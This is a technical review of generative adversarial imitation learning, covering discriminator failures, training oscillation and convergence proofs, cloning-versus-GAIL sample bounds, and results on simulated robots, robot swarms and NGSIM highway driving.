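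In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues (2025) use a fixed rule to remove irrelevant visual detail instead of learning what to ignore. They replace each video frame with a map of brightness changes between two frames, in which a pixel is +1 if its log brightness rose by more than a threshold, −1 if it fell by more than that, and 0 otherwise. Doubling the brightness of both frames leaves the map unchanged, because the logarithms rise by the same amount. To keep the edges of stationary objects visible, they shift one frame by a pixel before comparing. The method requires no random-behaviour data, but the engineer has to know in advance that colour, texture and overall brightness don't matter. It is therefore unsuitable for an instruction such as "stack the red cube on the blue one", which depends on colour.

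### Features missing from the reward

A discriminator can also lack a feature that matters. The lane-only discriminator, for example, could not distinguish a weaving driver from a steady one. More demonstrations would not help, because the feature would still be missing from its inputs.

*Injective State-Image Mapping facilitates Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chaudhury, Kimura and colleagues, 2018) gives a condition under which the discriminator can use images instead of states. If every state produces a different image, the density ratio between expert and learner is the same for images as for states, so a learner that matches the expert's images also matches its states. The condition fails when an object hides part of the robot, or when something moves away from the camera while growing so that its image stays the same. It would also fail in traffic if a lorry hid a braking car.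 The paper's discriminator compares pairs of successive images, because a single image generally does not show speed.

On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the video method scored 2,506 with one demonstration, compared with 5,674 for GAIL trained on exact states and actions. With 25 demonstrations, both scored about 5,600. On the one-legged Hopper, the video method still scored lower than GAIL with 25 demonstrations, at 2,812 compared with 3,734.

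Sometimes a relevant feature is present in the input but hardly affects the reward. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a simulated version of Klask, a table game in which each player uses a magnet to move a peg and hit a ball. They took states from the expert's games and varied only the distance between peg and ball. The discriminator's output fell steadily with distance, so it had learned to associate being near the ball with expert play. But D ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52, a difference of about 0.05 in reward under −log(1 − D). The learner ended up waiting near the centre.

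Sohm and colleagues caution that the narrow range may not have caused the failure. The expert never commanded more than 0.2 metres per second in either direction, while the learner commanded the maximum of 1.0 on 99.65 per cent of steps, so the discriminator might have relied on action size alone. Its accuracy of 55 to 60 per cent makes that doubtful, since action size would have separated the two almost perfectly. The team had paused the discriminator's training whenever it recognised more than 75 per cent of the learner's samples, which may have kept it from using even this obvious difference.

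## How the alternating training converges or fails

Pausing updates to the discriminator, as the Klask team did, keeps it from improving too fast for the policy to keep up. The two networks need this balance because each one's updates change the other's target.

On the three-lane road, a policy trained only on the first discriminator's reward would end up always in the centre, where the expert spends only 80 per cent of its time. A discriminator retrained on that behaviour gives D = 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or 0.44, in the centre and D = 1 in the side lanes, which only the expert now uses. The new reward moves the policy back to the side lanes. If the policy again fully optimises the reward and leaves the centre altogether, D becomes 1 in the centre and the policy returns. The reward has to keep changing, but the policy never settles if it fully optimises each version.

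The strength of the push depends on the reward formula. At D = 1, both −log(1 − D) and the log-odds are infinite, whereas log D is 0, only 0.81 above its value in the centre. Chirra and colleagues describe GAIL's usual reward as encouraging only the pairs that the learner visits too rarely, while the log-odds also penalise the pairs it visits too often.

### Limiting each policy step

Each round of Ho and Ermon's algorithm consists of practice trips, one gradient step on the discriminator and one policy step. The policy step uses the updated discriminator's reward and has to stay within a limit:

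$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right]\le\delta$$

This limit is the trust region. The KL term measures how much the action probabilities change, averaged over the states in the stored trips, and δ is a small number. The limit guards against noise in the policy's gradient. It also suits a reward that is accurate only near the current policy. With δ = 0.01, the first step on the three-lane road could change the learner's split across the left, centre and right lanes from 50, 30 and 20 per cent to about 44, 36 and 20 per cent.

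A related rule subtracts a penalty for change instead of setting a hard limit, which makes the three-lane case easy to solve by hand. Suppose the driver can choose any lane at each step, the reward is the log-odds, and the discriminator is the best possible one in every round. The policy that maximises the expected reward minus KL(new ‖ old)/η is then

$$p_{\text{new}}\;\propto\;p_{\text{old}}\left(\frac{p_E}{p_{\text{old}}}\right)^{\eta}$$

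A larger η allows a larger step. Each round multiplies the learner's error in a lane, log(p/p_E), by 1 − η, apart from the rescaling that makes the shares sum to 1. The table gives the learner's resulting percentages for the three lanes. The expert's percentages are 10, 80 and 10.

| η | After one round | After two rounds | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26, 57, 17 | 17, 70, 13 | approach the expert steadily |
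| 1.5 | 3, 92, 5 | 17, 70, 13 | overshoot by less each time |
| 2.5 | 0, 99, 1 | 87, 2, 11 | overshoot by more each time |

With the same reward and discriminator, training can therefore either converge or swing more and more widely, depending on the size of the policy's step. Real driving is more complicated because an action also affects later states, and a network can't adjust each probability separately.

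### Discriminators that are too weak or too strong

A real discriminator takes one or a few gradient steps per round, so it lags behind the policy. Suppose its output is always right for the policy of the previous round. The error then follows

$$e_{t+1}=e_t-\eta\,e_{t-1}$$

This oscillates for any η above 0.25, and the swings grow for any η above 1. At η = 0.5, where an up-to-date discriminator gave steady progress, the learner oscillates around the expert's shares with a period of about eight rounds before settling. A slow discriminator keeps penalising the left lane after the learner has moved out of it.

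A discriminator that is too strong distinguishes almost everything the learner does from the demonstrations. The reward −log(1 − D) then barely differs between lanes, as in the lighting example, and noise in the estimated returns can easily hide the difference.

Xu and colleagues varied the weight of a gradient penalty on the discriminator in experiments on three simulated robots. Intermediate weights of 0.1 and 1 gave better learning curves than no penalty or a weight of 10. Their theory also suggests using fewer layers in the discriminator, but this made no significant difference to performance.

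### Damping the oscillation

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, used control theory to study whether training would stay at the point where the policy exactly copies the expert and D is 0.5 everywhere. They modelled D and the policy's action probabilities with differential equations and found that training with an entropy bonus does not stay there. The discriminator's reward at that point is the same for every action, but the bonus still rewards randomness, so the policy drifts away from the expert.

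The paper presents this as a proof that GAIL cannot converge to the desired state. The proof applies only if the entropy bonus has a positive weight, and it doesn't rule out convergence to some other policy. When the weight is zero, the exact copy is a resting point, and Ho and Ermon used zero on every task but one. The entropy bonus therefore can't be the general reason training oscillates.

Their equations do contain a better explanation. Luo and colleagues simplify the problem to decisions that last a single step. Let x be how far D is above 0.5 for some action, and y how far the learner's probability of that action is above the expert's probability, E. Near the exact copy and without an entropy bonus, their linearised equations become

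$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-(8cE+k)\,x-2c\,y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=2c\,x$$

where c is the probability of the state and k is extra damping, which is zero in standard GAIL. An action with a high D becomes more common, and its D then falls, but by that time the action may already be too common. This is how a pendulum overshoots. The term 8cE works like friction, so there is least of it for actions that the expert rarely takes. With c = 1 and k = 0, each full swing is 28 per cent as large as the one before if E is 0.1, but 88 per cent if E is 0.01. Setting k to 1 lowers these figures to 4 and 17 per cent.

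Luo and colleagues add the damping through a penalty of (k/2)(D − ½)² in the discriminator's loss. Their full design also includes a term that cancels the policy's drift. They prove that with both terms, one-step training converges if it starts close enough to the exact copy. The determinant printed in the proof has a sign error, but this only makes their conditions stricter than necessary. The practical version omits the policy term because it requires the expert's action probabilities, which are what the learner is trying to find. This version reduces the oscillation but does not remove the entropy drift, and it has no convergence guarantee.

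The penalty also weakens the reward. For the first learner on the three-lane road, the penalty moves the best D in the left lane from 0.17 to 0.21 if k is 1, and to 0.40 if k is 10. Luo and colleagues tried k values of 0.1, 1 and 10 with standard GAIL on simulated robots. In general, all three values brought the learner to the expert's score sooner and with less oscillation.

They also added the penalty to the absorbing-state method of Kostrikov and colleagues, using four demonstrations and five training runs per robot. They report that Hopper converged about five times faster and that Ant's score oscillated over a range about ten times smaller. On all five robots, the final distance between the learner's and expert's state distributions was less than half what it was without the penalty. But Walker2d learned barely faster, needing 0.41 million updates to reach 95 per cent of the maximum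 score, compared with 0.43 million without the penalty.

With a diffusion discriminator, the penalty lowered the average score on Ant from 5,143 to 4,207. This was a better imitation of the expert, which scored 4,228.

### Exploding gradients

Training sometimes fails suddenly. In *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) compared algorithms that learn deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state, with algorithms that learn stochastic policies, which choose at random from a distribution. They repeated training 11 times on three simulated robots. The deterministic versions failed in more than 36 per cent of runs, usually from early in training, and did not recover. The stochastic versions always converged but took about ten times as long as successful deterministic runs.

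In the proposed explanation, a deterministic policy is the limit of a normal distribution around an action h(s) as its spread σ shrinks to zero. The gradient then contains the factor (a − h(s))/σ², where a is the expert's action. For a mismatch of 0.5 between the two actions, this factor is 50 at σ = 0.1 and 5,000 at σ = 0.01. Wang and colleagues prove that the probability of the gradient becoming infinite is at least the probability of such a mismatch.

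The theorem is less convincing than the experiment. As printed, the gradient also contains the probability density that the policy assigns to the expert's action. For a fixed mismatch, this density shrinks faster than 1/σ² grows as σ shrinks, so the product should go to zero. The deterministic algorithms also compute their gradients differently, by differentiating an estimate of the return with respect to the action.

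Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the reward −log(1 − D) and propose clipping it to a limited range during training. Switching to the log-odds also helped. But the log-odds also grow without bound as D approaches 1, so very large rewards are probably not the whole cause. The two formulas differ most when D is near 0, where −log(1 − D) is almost flat. This fits their observation that the deterministic learners often got rewards near zero from the start.

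### What the convergence proofs cover

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) lists three ways adversarial training can fail: it can diverge, collapse onto a few of the real behaviours, or cycle around the equilibrium. It attributes the cycling in standard generative adversarial networks to losses that are non-convex in the networks' weights, but cycling can also occur without non-convexity. Suppose one player chooses x to lower the product xy and the other chooses y to raise it. The product is linear in each player's choice, yet simultaneous gradient steps circle the solution at (0, 0) and slowly spiral outwards. The average position over a full circle is still close to the solution, which is why many proofs concern an average of all the policies from training.

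According to Luo and colleagues, earlier work proved that GAIL converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help but the policy may still differ from the expert's. Proofs of convergence to the expert's policy required strong assumptions, such as independent samples or an environment with linear structure.

A newer result comes from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*. Their method penalises large squared rewards and keeps the policy close to a reference policy, which could be a behavioural clone. They measure the combined amount that could be gained by changing the reward alone and by changing the policy alone, which is zero at a saddle point. After K practice trips and with N demonstrations, this gap is at most of the order of

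$$\frac{1}{K}+\frac{1}{N}$$

Halving the gap takes about twice the data, whereas it would take four times as much if the gap shrank with the square root of the data. The guarantee covers a mixture that picks one of the K policies at random at the start of each trip, not the last policy on its own.

The result assumes that the set of possible rewards is convex and that the learner's value estimates can represent every target that arises in planning. The algorithm also needs bonuses for exploring unfamiliar behaviour. The number of practice trips grows with the fifth power of the trip length, which contributes a factor of ten billion for trips of 100 steps. The paper has no experiments.

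Zhou and colleagues caution that the fast rate applies to the objective with fixed penalties and does not directly carry over to the ordinary difference in return. This is because K is proportional to 1/(τε), where ε is the target gap and τ is the weight that ties the policy to the reference. Bringing the ordinary difference down to ε would require reducing τ roughly in proportion to ε, so K would again scale as 1/ε².

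### Learning from a finite set of recordings

A learner that matched the recordings exactly could never use a state-action pair that is missing from them. If the recordings contain 1,000 different pairs, each with a share of 0.001, those shares add up to 1, so the learner could not use any other pair, even a sensible one.

Replacing exact matching with the Jensen–Shannon divergence does not solve this by itself. Two finite samples of continuous data almost never overlap, so their divergence is log 2 however similar the drivers are. The discriminator's limited capacity is what makes the comparison softer. Xu and colleagues therefore analyse a different distance:

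$$d(p_E,p_\pi)=\max_{D}\left(\mathbb{E}_E[D]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[D]\right)$$

The maximum covers only the functions that the discriminator's network can represent. A learner can visit unrecorded pairs without penalty, as long as the averages of all these functions stay the same. If the set of functions is not too rich, averages over *m* recorded pairs differ from the true averages by an amount on the order of 1/√m.

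### Demonstrations and the length of the task

Write H for the effective number of steps, which is 1/(1 − γ) in the discounted setting. For a deterministic expert, a set of |Π| candidate policies that includes the expert's, and rewards of size at most 1, Xu and colleagues bound the difference in return for behavioural cloning by

$$\frac{2H^2}{m}\left(\log|\Pi|+\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. Their bound for GAIL is H times a constant that depends on the true reward, times the sum of three errors. These come from the limits of the policy class, the finite sample, and training that stops short of the optimum. The sampling error falls as 1/√m.

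GAIL's bound grows more slowly than cloning's with the task length H, but it also shrinks more slowly with the number of recorded pairs m. Ignoring constants, GAIL's bound is H/√m and cloning's is H²/m, so cloning's is smaller once m exceeds about H². A task ten times as long needs a hundred times as many pairs to reach that point. The experiments had the same pattern. With three demonstrations on simulated robots, cloning fell behind GAIL as γ approached 1, but it was competitive when demonstrations were plentiful.

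The finding of Foster and colleagues that cloning need not suffer from long tasks rests on a different bound. For *n* complete demonstrations by a deterministic expert, they bound the loss from cloning with the logarithmic loss by

$$\frac{8R}{n}\log\frac{2|\Pi|}{\delta}$$

where R is the largest possible total reward. The length of the task does not appear. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = H and the bound grows in proportion to H, not H².

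The argument counts trips that contain any disagreement with the expert, rather than individual wrong steps. A clone that errs on one step in a thousand disagrees with the expert on about one in ten trips of 100 steps. Fifty demonstrations of that length would have a more than 99 per cent chance of revealing at least one disagreement. On trips of 1,000 steps, the clone would disagree with the expert on 63 per cent of them. Small errors do more damage on long trips, but they are also easier to detect. The clone and the expert visit the same states until their first disagreement, so the count is the same whichever of them is driving.

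The results of Foster and colleagues conflict with those of Xu and colleagues partly because the two groups count data differently. Xu and colleagues count independent state-action pairs (*m*), while Foster and colleagues count trajectories (*n*), each *H* steps long. If the pairs within a trajectory were independent, *n* trajectories would supply *m* = *nH* pairs, and *H*²/*m* would equal *H*/*n*. Foster and colleagues reach the *H*/*n* rate even though successive pairs depend on each other.

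The bound assumes that the same policy, or at least the same weights, serves every step. Using a separate policy for each step brings back the H² dependence. A stochastic expert is also harder to learn from. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed then grows with H² if every step can earn a reward, even for a learner that can ask the expert what to do. The number also grows with the size of the policy class. With a million candidate policies and 95 per cent confidence, keeping the loss to at most a tenth of R requires about 1,400 demonstrations. A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each would raise that to about 18 million, so the bound is more useful for showing how the requirement scales than for estimating how many demonstrations are actually needed.

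In two of Foster and colleagues' experiments, the loss grew with the length of the task, slightly for a car dodging obstacles between lanes and more clearly for a small language model closing brackets. They attribute this to the experts becoming more complex as the task got longer. On the walking robot, squared error worked about as well as the logarithmic loss, so the choice of loss may matter less in practice than in the proof.

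The table collects the bounds, leaving out constants and the complexity of the function classes.

| Result | Bound | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, Xu and colleagues | H²/m | Deterministic expert among the candidates; independent pairs |
| Cloning, Foster and colleagues | H/n | Deterministic expert among the candidates; weights shared across steps |
| Cloning, random expert, Foster and colleagues | H/√n | Expert among the candidates; weights shared across steps |
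| GAIL, Xu and colleagues | H/√m, plus policy-class and training errors | Discriminators can express the true reward |
| Two penalties, Zhou and colleagues | 1/K + 1/N | Convex set of rewards; fixed penalties; measures the penalised gap |

Foster and colleagues also conclude that online imitation cannot generally beat cloning, but by online imitation they mean methods like DAgger, which consult the expert during training. They treat methods like GAIL, in which the learner practises without the expert, as a separate case. Even so, the known rates do not show that adversarial methods generally need fewer demonstrations than cloning. In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, cloning a random expert to within ε takes a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε². Earlier adversarial methods for equally general settings need the same order of demonstrations, plus a similar number of practice trips.

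The case for adversarial imitation is stronger when no candidate policy can copy the expert exactly. If the best candidate still disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of steps, a clone trained to minimise such disagreements can lose as much as H²ε. The logarithmic loss avoids this under a stricter condition on how closely some candidate matches the expert's whole trips. In GAIL's bound, the corresponding error is the smallest mismatch in visits that any candidate can achieve, and it is multiplied by H rather than H². Human drivers are probably experts that no candidate can copy exactly. A network too simple to predict every steering movement may still keep to similar speeds and lanes, and practice in the simulator lets it find the errors it can recover from.

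## Tests on simulated robots and highway driving

Practice in a simulator helps an imitator only if the surrogate reward leads it to behave well. Researchers usually test this on tasks with a known reward. They train an expert on that reward by reinforcement learning, record its behaviour, and give the imitator the recordings but not the reward. They then run the trained imitator's policy and score it with the withheld reward.

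This tests the performance claim because the imitator is not given the scores, so it can score highly only by learning from the surrogate reward. It is an easier test than imitating human drivers, though, because an expert made this way was trained to maximise a reward that depends on states and actions, often with a network much like the imitator's, and human drivers may differ in both respects.

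### GAIL's first benchmark

Ho and Ermon ran the test on nine tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of simulated environments. Three are small classic problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and driving a weak car up a steep hill. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target. In the other five, a simulated robot has to move forward. The hardest is a humanoid, whose policy takes in 376 numbers and outputs 17. Each demonstration supplied only about 50 state-action pairs.

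The table gives scores for the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations, rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning, fewest | GAIL, fewest | Cloning, most | GAIL, most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 to 10 | 29 | 100 | 87 | 100 |
| Acrobot | 1 to 10 | 56 | 98 | 84 | 97 |
| Mountain Car | 1 to 10 | 62 | 97 | 76 | 98 |
| Reacher | 4 to 18 | 82 | −61 | 98 | 89 |
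| HalfCheetah | 4 to 25 | −4 | 101 | 84 | 108 |
| Hopper | 4 to 25 | 1 | 101 | 95 | 100 |
| Walker | 4 to 25 | 0 | 73 | 24 | 102 |
| Ant | 4 to 25 | 39 | 76 | 77 | 98 |
| Humanoid | 80 to 240 | 13 | 107 | 59 | 108 |

GAIL scored below 70 in only one setting, Reacher with four demonstrations. On the humanoid it reached the expert's score with 80 demonstrations, or about 4,000 pairs, while cloning stayed below 60 even with 240. GAIL needed 75 million simulated steps of practice on this task, whereas cloning needs none.

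Survival bias may have helped GAIL on Hopper, Walker, Ant and the humanoid, where a fall ends the episode. HalfCheetah is probably the cleanest evidence in the set because its episodes all have the same length. GAIL matched the expert there with four demonstrations, while cloning did slightly worse than random.

Practice alone doesn't explain GAIL's lead. Ho and Ermon gave the same amount of practice to two older methods whose rewards are weighted sums of fixed features. One, which matches feature totals as Abbeel and Ng did, equalled the expert on Hopper with four demonstrations. But on Ant both methods scored between −2,053 and −6,252 before rescaling, far below the random policy's −70. This fits the requirement that the discriminator's family of functions should include something close to the true reward. On the three classic problems, the older methods did about as well as GAIL. Ho and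 Ermon write that GAIL beat every baseline on these problems, but in their results feature matching scored slightly higher in four of the twelve settings.

On Reacher, GAIL with four demonstrations did worse than acting at random, and a small entropy bonus raised its score only from −61 to 28. One plausible reason is that the target's position is part of the state and the arm cannot change it. Four demonstrations contain at most four targets, so the discriminator could identify expert data by the target's position, much as it memorised block positions in the lifting task. Ho and Ermon did not test this explanation. With 11 demonstrations, GAIL scored about the same as cloning.

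Smaller differences in the table deserve little weight. Ho and Ermon averaged over seven training runs for the three classic problems and Reacher, but for the five walking and running robots they report 50 test trips and no repeated training. Cloning's score on Walker fell from 89 with 11 demonstrations to 24 with 25 demonstrations, presumably because of luck in training, since more data should help.

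### What half a million agents added

The large comparison by Orsini and colleagues used the same five robots and a simulated five-fingered hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. Each imitator received every twentieth pair from 11 demonstrations. Its score was the average hidden reward over ten evaluations spread across training, so settings that learned quickly scored higher.

Rescaling the inputs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a detail that papers barely mention, often changed the score more than switching the reward formula or the reinforcement learning algorithm did. Rescaling helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a successor to the trust region method, learns almost entirely from fresh trips, and it needed far more practice than algorithms that reuse stored experience.

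In the comparison, starting from a cloned policy gave very small gains in most environments, although Ho and Ermon had expected it to speed up learning significantly. The policy usually got worse at the start of training because its first updates relied on a discriminator and a value estimate that still had random weights.

Discriminators with a single hidden layer gave the best results on every task. Without other regularisation, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Among explicit regularisation methods, spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer's output can change when its input changes, worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay, the standard ways to reduce overfitting in supervised learning, did about as well as the gradient penalty designed for adversarial training.

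However, none of the restraints made much difference on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker or Ant. A good score on robots like these is therefore weak evidence that a new restraint works, yet earlier papers had often tested only on them.

The finding that matters most for driving is Orsini and colleagues' conclusion that demonstrations by trained agents are a poor proxy for human ones. For the door and hammer tasks, they had demonstrations from both people and trained agents. Imitating people required a more constrained discriminator, smaller networks and lower learning rates. It also worked better when the discriminator ignored the expert's actions, although including them had helped with most trained agents. People pause to think, and their demonstrations varied in length while the imitator's episodes did not, so Orsini and colleagues suspect that the imitator had to make similar movements at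 a different speed.

Human demonstrations also weaken the test, because a person may not pursue exactly what the hidden reward measures. The door task's reward is highest when the door is fully open, but a person might stop slightly earlier, so a perfect imitator of that person would lose points. Orsini and colleagues still consider the hidden reward a reasonable measure.

The researchers also used the true reward to choose the best settings, which someone with only recordings could not do. The scores therefore show how well the method can perform with good tuning, and a first attempt on a new task may do much worse.

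### Scoring higher than the expert

Recent methods need much less practice. Li and colleagues' method, which adds generated demonstrations, started from a single demonstration of 1,000 pairs and converged after about 210,000 steps on Hopper and 180,000 on HalfCheetah. Ho and Ermon used 25 million steps on each, although their smallest demonstration sets had 200 pairs. The newer method reuses stored experience, which is consistent with the 2021 finding.

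Its highest average returns were 5,345 on Ant (the expert scored 4,228), 3,441 on Hopper (3,402) and 5,885 on HalfCheetah (4,663). The paper presents this as surpassing human experts, but the demonstrator was presumably a program, because the Ant expert's score is the same as that of the agent Ho and Ermon trained on the true cost in 2016.

A policy that visited the same states and took the same actions as the Ant expert would earn 4,228, so one that earns 26 per cent more must be behaving differently. Although it performs better, it is a worse imitation of the expert, and a table of returns cannot show this as a fault. Picking the highest point of a training run also uses the hidden reward to decide when to stop.

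### A robot swarm with human operators

A study with human demonstrators shows the same tension. Kraus and Kuckling (2026), in *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, trained a single policy to control each of three small wheeled robots. An operator at a screen demonstrated six missions with commands such as "stop", "come" and "leave". For comparison, the researchers also used demonstrations by PPO agents trained on a reward for each mission.

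The policy receives only what one robot can sense: its speed, the nearest robot in each of five directions up to two metres away, the colour of the floor and whether it has bumped into something. The discriminator receives the robot's action and 23 numbers about the whole swarm, such as its average speed, how closely the robots are grouped and when they last visited each part of the arena. Kraus and Kuckling repeated the training five times for each combination of mission and demonstrator type.

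Imitation worked for standing still and for driving at full speed. In the full-speed mission, the robots that imitated the operators outscored them. The operators' robots drove straight until they met a wall and then turned on the spot, which slowed them down. The imitators scored higher because they learned to steer around obstacles while moving. Imitators still picked up some of their demonstrators' habits. Those trained on the operators' demonstrations covered the whole arena, as the operators' robots did, whereas those trained on PPO agents turned almost on the spot, as those agents did.

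In a mission to drive at a constant 0.1 metres per second, the robots stopped and started at random and scored lower than before training. Kraus and Kuckling could not explain this.

When the mission was to gather in one place, the robots learned better from PPO agents than from human operators. The operators brought the robots together quickly and then left them standing for the rest of the 51 seconds. Most of the recorded pairs showed a stationary swarm, so the imitators mostly learned to stand still and approached each other only slowly. Most of the PPO agents kept moving after they had gathered, and the robots imitated them well. When the mission was to spread out, the imitators did only slightly better than the untrained policy. The operator could space the robots across the arena, but each robot senses others only within two metres, so nothing prompts it to move further once no others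 are in range.

The last mission was foraging, in which robots carry virtual items between two coloured zones. Operators usually scored more than 150 points, but no PPO agent reached 100. The imitators learned to move faster but still moved at random, so they found the zones only by accident. The operators' robots visited the zones so often that the discriminator could easily tell them from the imitators. Kraus and Kuckling conclude that the reward became flat because no improvement the policy could make was enough to change the discriminator's classification.

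Occupancy matching assumes that some available policy can match the expert. That assumption fails for foraging and spreading out because the operators acted on information that the robots lacked, and more practice or a better reward formula would not have supplied it. Kraus and Kuckling say that they chose the discriminator's 23 input features ad hoc and that these probably affected the results too.

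They also ran the policies on real robots for every mission except foraging, and the behaviours remained recognisable. The constant-speed mission went better than in simulation because a safety layer that prevents collisions changed how the robots moved.

### The highway study

Nobody knows the reward that drivers follow, so Kuefler and colleagues compared simulated driving with recorded driving instead of using a hidden reward. Their NGSIM recordings cover 45 minutes of traffic on about 640 metres of US Highway 101 in Los Angeles and another 45 minutes on about 500 metres of Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

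At each step the policy network receives 51 numbers. Eight describe the car and its place in the lane, such as its speed, heading and distance from the lane markings. Forty come from 20 simulated laser beams around the car, which each measure the distance to the first vehicle within 100 metres and how fast that distance is changing. The last three are indicators that change from 0 to 1 if the car collides, leaves the road or reverses. The network outputs the mean and spread of a distribution over acceleration and turn rate, and the simulator draws the action from it.

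The indicators bring in some domain knowledge, although Kuefler and colleagues describe the surrogate as learned without any. Recorded drivers almost never trigger them, so a value of 1 nearly always means the step came from the learner, and the discriminator can easily learn to give that step a low reward. The designers also chose to end a trip at each of these events. The set-up therefore helped GAIL most with staying on the road.

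They trained four networks, using GAIL and cloning, each with and without a memory of earlier steps. There were three other baselines:

- a rule-based driver that follows the Intelligent Driver Model for speed and a rule called MOBIL for lane changes
- mixture regression, an older form of cloning
- a fixed bell curve of actions, which ignores the road completely

Each model drove 1,000 ten-second scenes, 20 times per scene, controlling one car while the others replayed their recorded paths. GAIL had trained in this same environment, while the cloned policies had never driven in it.

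The first measure was how far the simulated car ended up from where the real one had been. For a quantity such as position or speed, the error after a time *T* is the square root of the average squared difference:

$$\text{error}(T)=\sqrt{\underset{i,\,k}{\text{mean}}\Big[\big(x_i(T)-y_{ik}(T)\big)^2\Big]}$$

Here x_i is the value in recorded trip *i*, and y_ik is the value in the *k*-th of its 20 simulations. The cloned network without memory had the lowest error for about the first two seconds. After that, its errors accumulated, and GAIL's trips were more stable.

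A low error on this measure partly indicates caution, because a simulated driver that always goes to the average human position has a lower error than one that imitates human drivers perfectly. If human drivers in the same situation end up at positions with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the driver that goes to the average position would have an error of 2 metres. A driver with exactly the human distribution would have an error of 2.8 metres, because its own variation adds to theirs.

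The second measure compared simulated and recorded trips on the distributions of single quantities, such as speed, turn rate and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The fixed bell curve did very well on everything except jerk, even though it only drives straight ahead and often crashes. Matching quantities one at a time is therefore far weaker than the visitation claim, which concerns states and actions together.

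The GAIL policy with memory matched human speeds, accelerations and times to collision well, but not turn rates or jerk. On straight road it kept alternating between small left and right turns. This may be partly because the discriminator scores one state and action at a time, without the previous action as an input. The team had left out the previous action because policies came to rely on it too heavily. Without it, the discriminator cannot directly detect that the steering flips back and forth. But its inputs do include the turn rate, so the missing previous action does not explain why the policy's turn rates were also distributed differently from human ones.

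The third set of measures counted events such as lane changes and hard braking. Only GAIL and the rule-based driver stayed on the road for extended stretches, which Kuefler and colleagues call perhaps the most striking result. GAIL also came closest to the human rate of lane changes. The version with memory matched the recordings most closely on every count except hard braking, because it rarely took extreme actions.

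The crash figures are less informative because the other cars react only by braking when they are about to hit the simulated car from behind. If the simulated car slows down where the real one did not, or changes lanes at a different time, a recorded car may drive into it. The rule-based driver should never collide, yet it crashed about as often as GAIL with memory. Kuefler and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation produces too many collisions and suggest that the unresponsive traffic explains the rule-based driver's crashes.

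All these results are about how closely the policy's behaviour matches the drivers'. They support the visitation claim for the quantities measured, over ten seconds, in the environment used for training. They can't show whether the policy achieved what the drivers were aiming for. For example, a simulated driver could match the human lane-change rate while changing lanes at moments that gain it nothing. Real drivers would probably dislike the unsteady steering, but the study doesn't measure how much.

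### Several learned drivers and hand-written penalties

A traffic simulator has to control many cars, so in 2018 Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained one shared policy on many cars at once. In 20-second runs with 100 controlled cars, this policy collided, drove off the road and braked hard less often than a policy trained on a single car.

They also changed the surrogate, replacing the classifier with a critic that gives each state-action pair a score of any size. The critic learns to make the expert's average score exceed the learner's by as much as possible, while a penalty discourages steep changes in the score. The program then rescaled the scores to an average of zero before using them as rewards, so an always-positive reward cannot account for these results.

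To reduce the undesirable driving that remained, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019) added hand-written penalties to the learned reward in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*. A car lost 2,000 points for a collision or for leaving the road, and 1,000 for braking harder than 3 m/s². In a second version, the largest penalty was 1,000, and two of the penalties grew gradually. The penalty for leaving the road began when the car was half a metre from the road's edge, and the penalty for braking began at 2 m/s². The team trained on the first 15 minutes of the Highway 101 recordings and tested on the other 30.

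Both versions reduced collisions, off-road driving and hard braking, as expected, since these were penalised. The number of lane changes, the time gaps between cars and the distribution of speeds also moved closer to the recordings, which is more informative because none of these were penalised. A likely reason is that a car that swerves or crashes disturbs the cars around it. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the team chose the size of the penalties by search and kept the best of three policies for each setting.

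The paper proves that penalties do not prevent convergence to the expert, provided that the expert never shows the penalized behavior. Human drivers almost never crash, but they do sometimes brake hard. In the 2017 study, GAIL differed from the recorded events mainly in that it rarely braked hard. A strong penalty on braking could therefore make simulated drivers gentler than real ones, which is a drawback in a simulator meant to test how an autonomous vehicle copes with sudden stops.

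These penalties bring back part of the hand-written reward that GAIL was supposed to replace. They don't contradict the original claim, since the learned part of the reward still doesn't have to resemble what drivers want. But they suggest that, with this amount of data and practice, the learned part was not enough to keep a hundred cars from disrupting one another.

The shared policy learns an average of all the recorded drivers, so it cannot reproduce different driving styles. The 2019 team lists this as a limitation.

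### From research code to industrial simulators

*Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues, 2022), which Kuefler co-wrote, applied a variant of GAIL on a much larger scale. It trained policies on more than 100,000 miles of driving by real vehicles in San Francisco. The method uses a model of how actions change the state, and its hierarchical design lets the policy follow any chosen route. The tests used simulated road users that react, which avoids the main defect of the 2017 crash figures. The best policy approached the expert's performance and could handle invented scenarios with destinations absent from the recordings.

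They stress that mixing the adversarial loss with a cloning loss was important. The 2021 comparison found little benefit from cloning, but it used cloning only to initialise the policy. A cloning loss kept throughout training can counteract a bad early discriminator.

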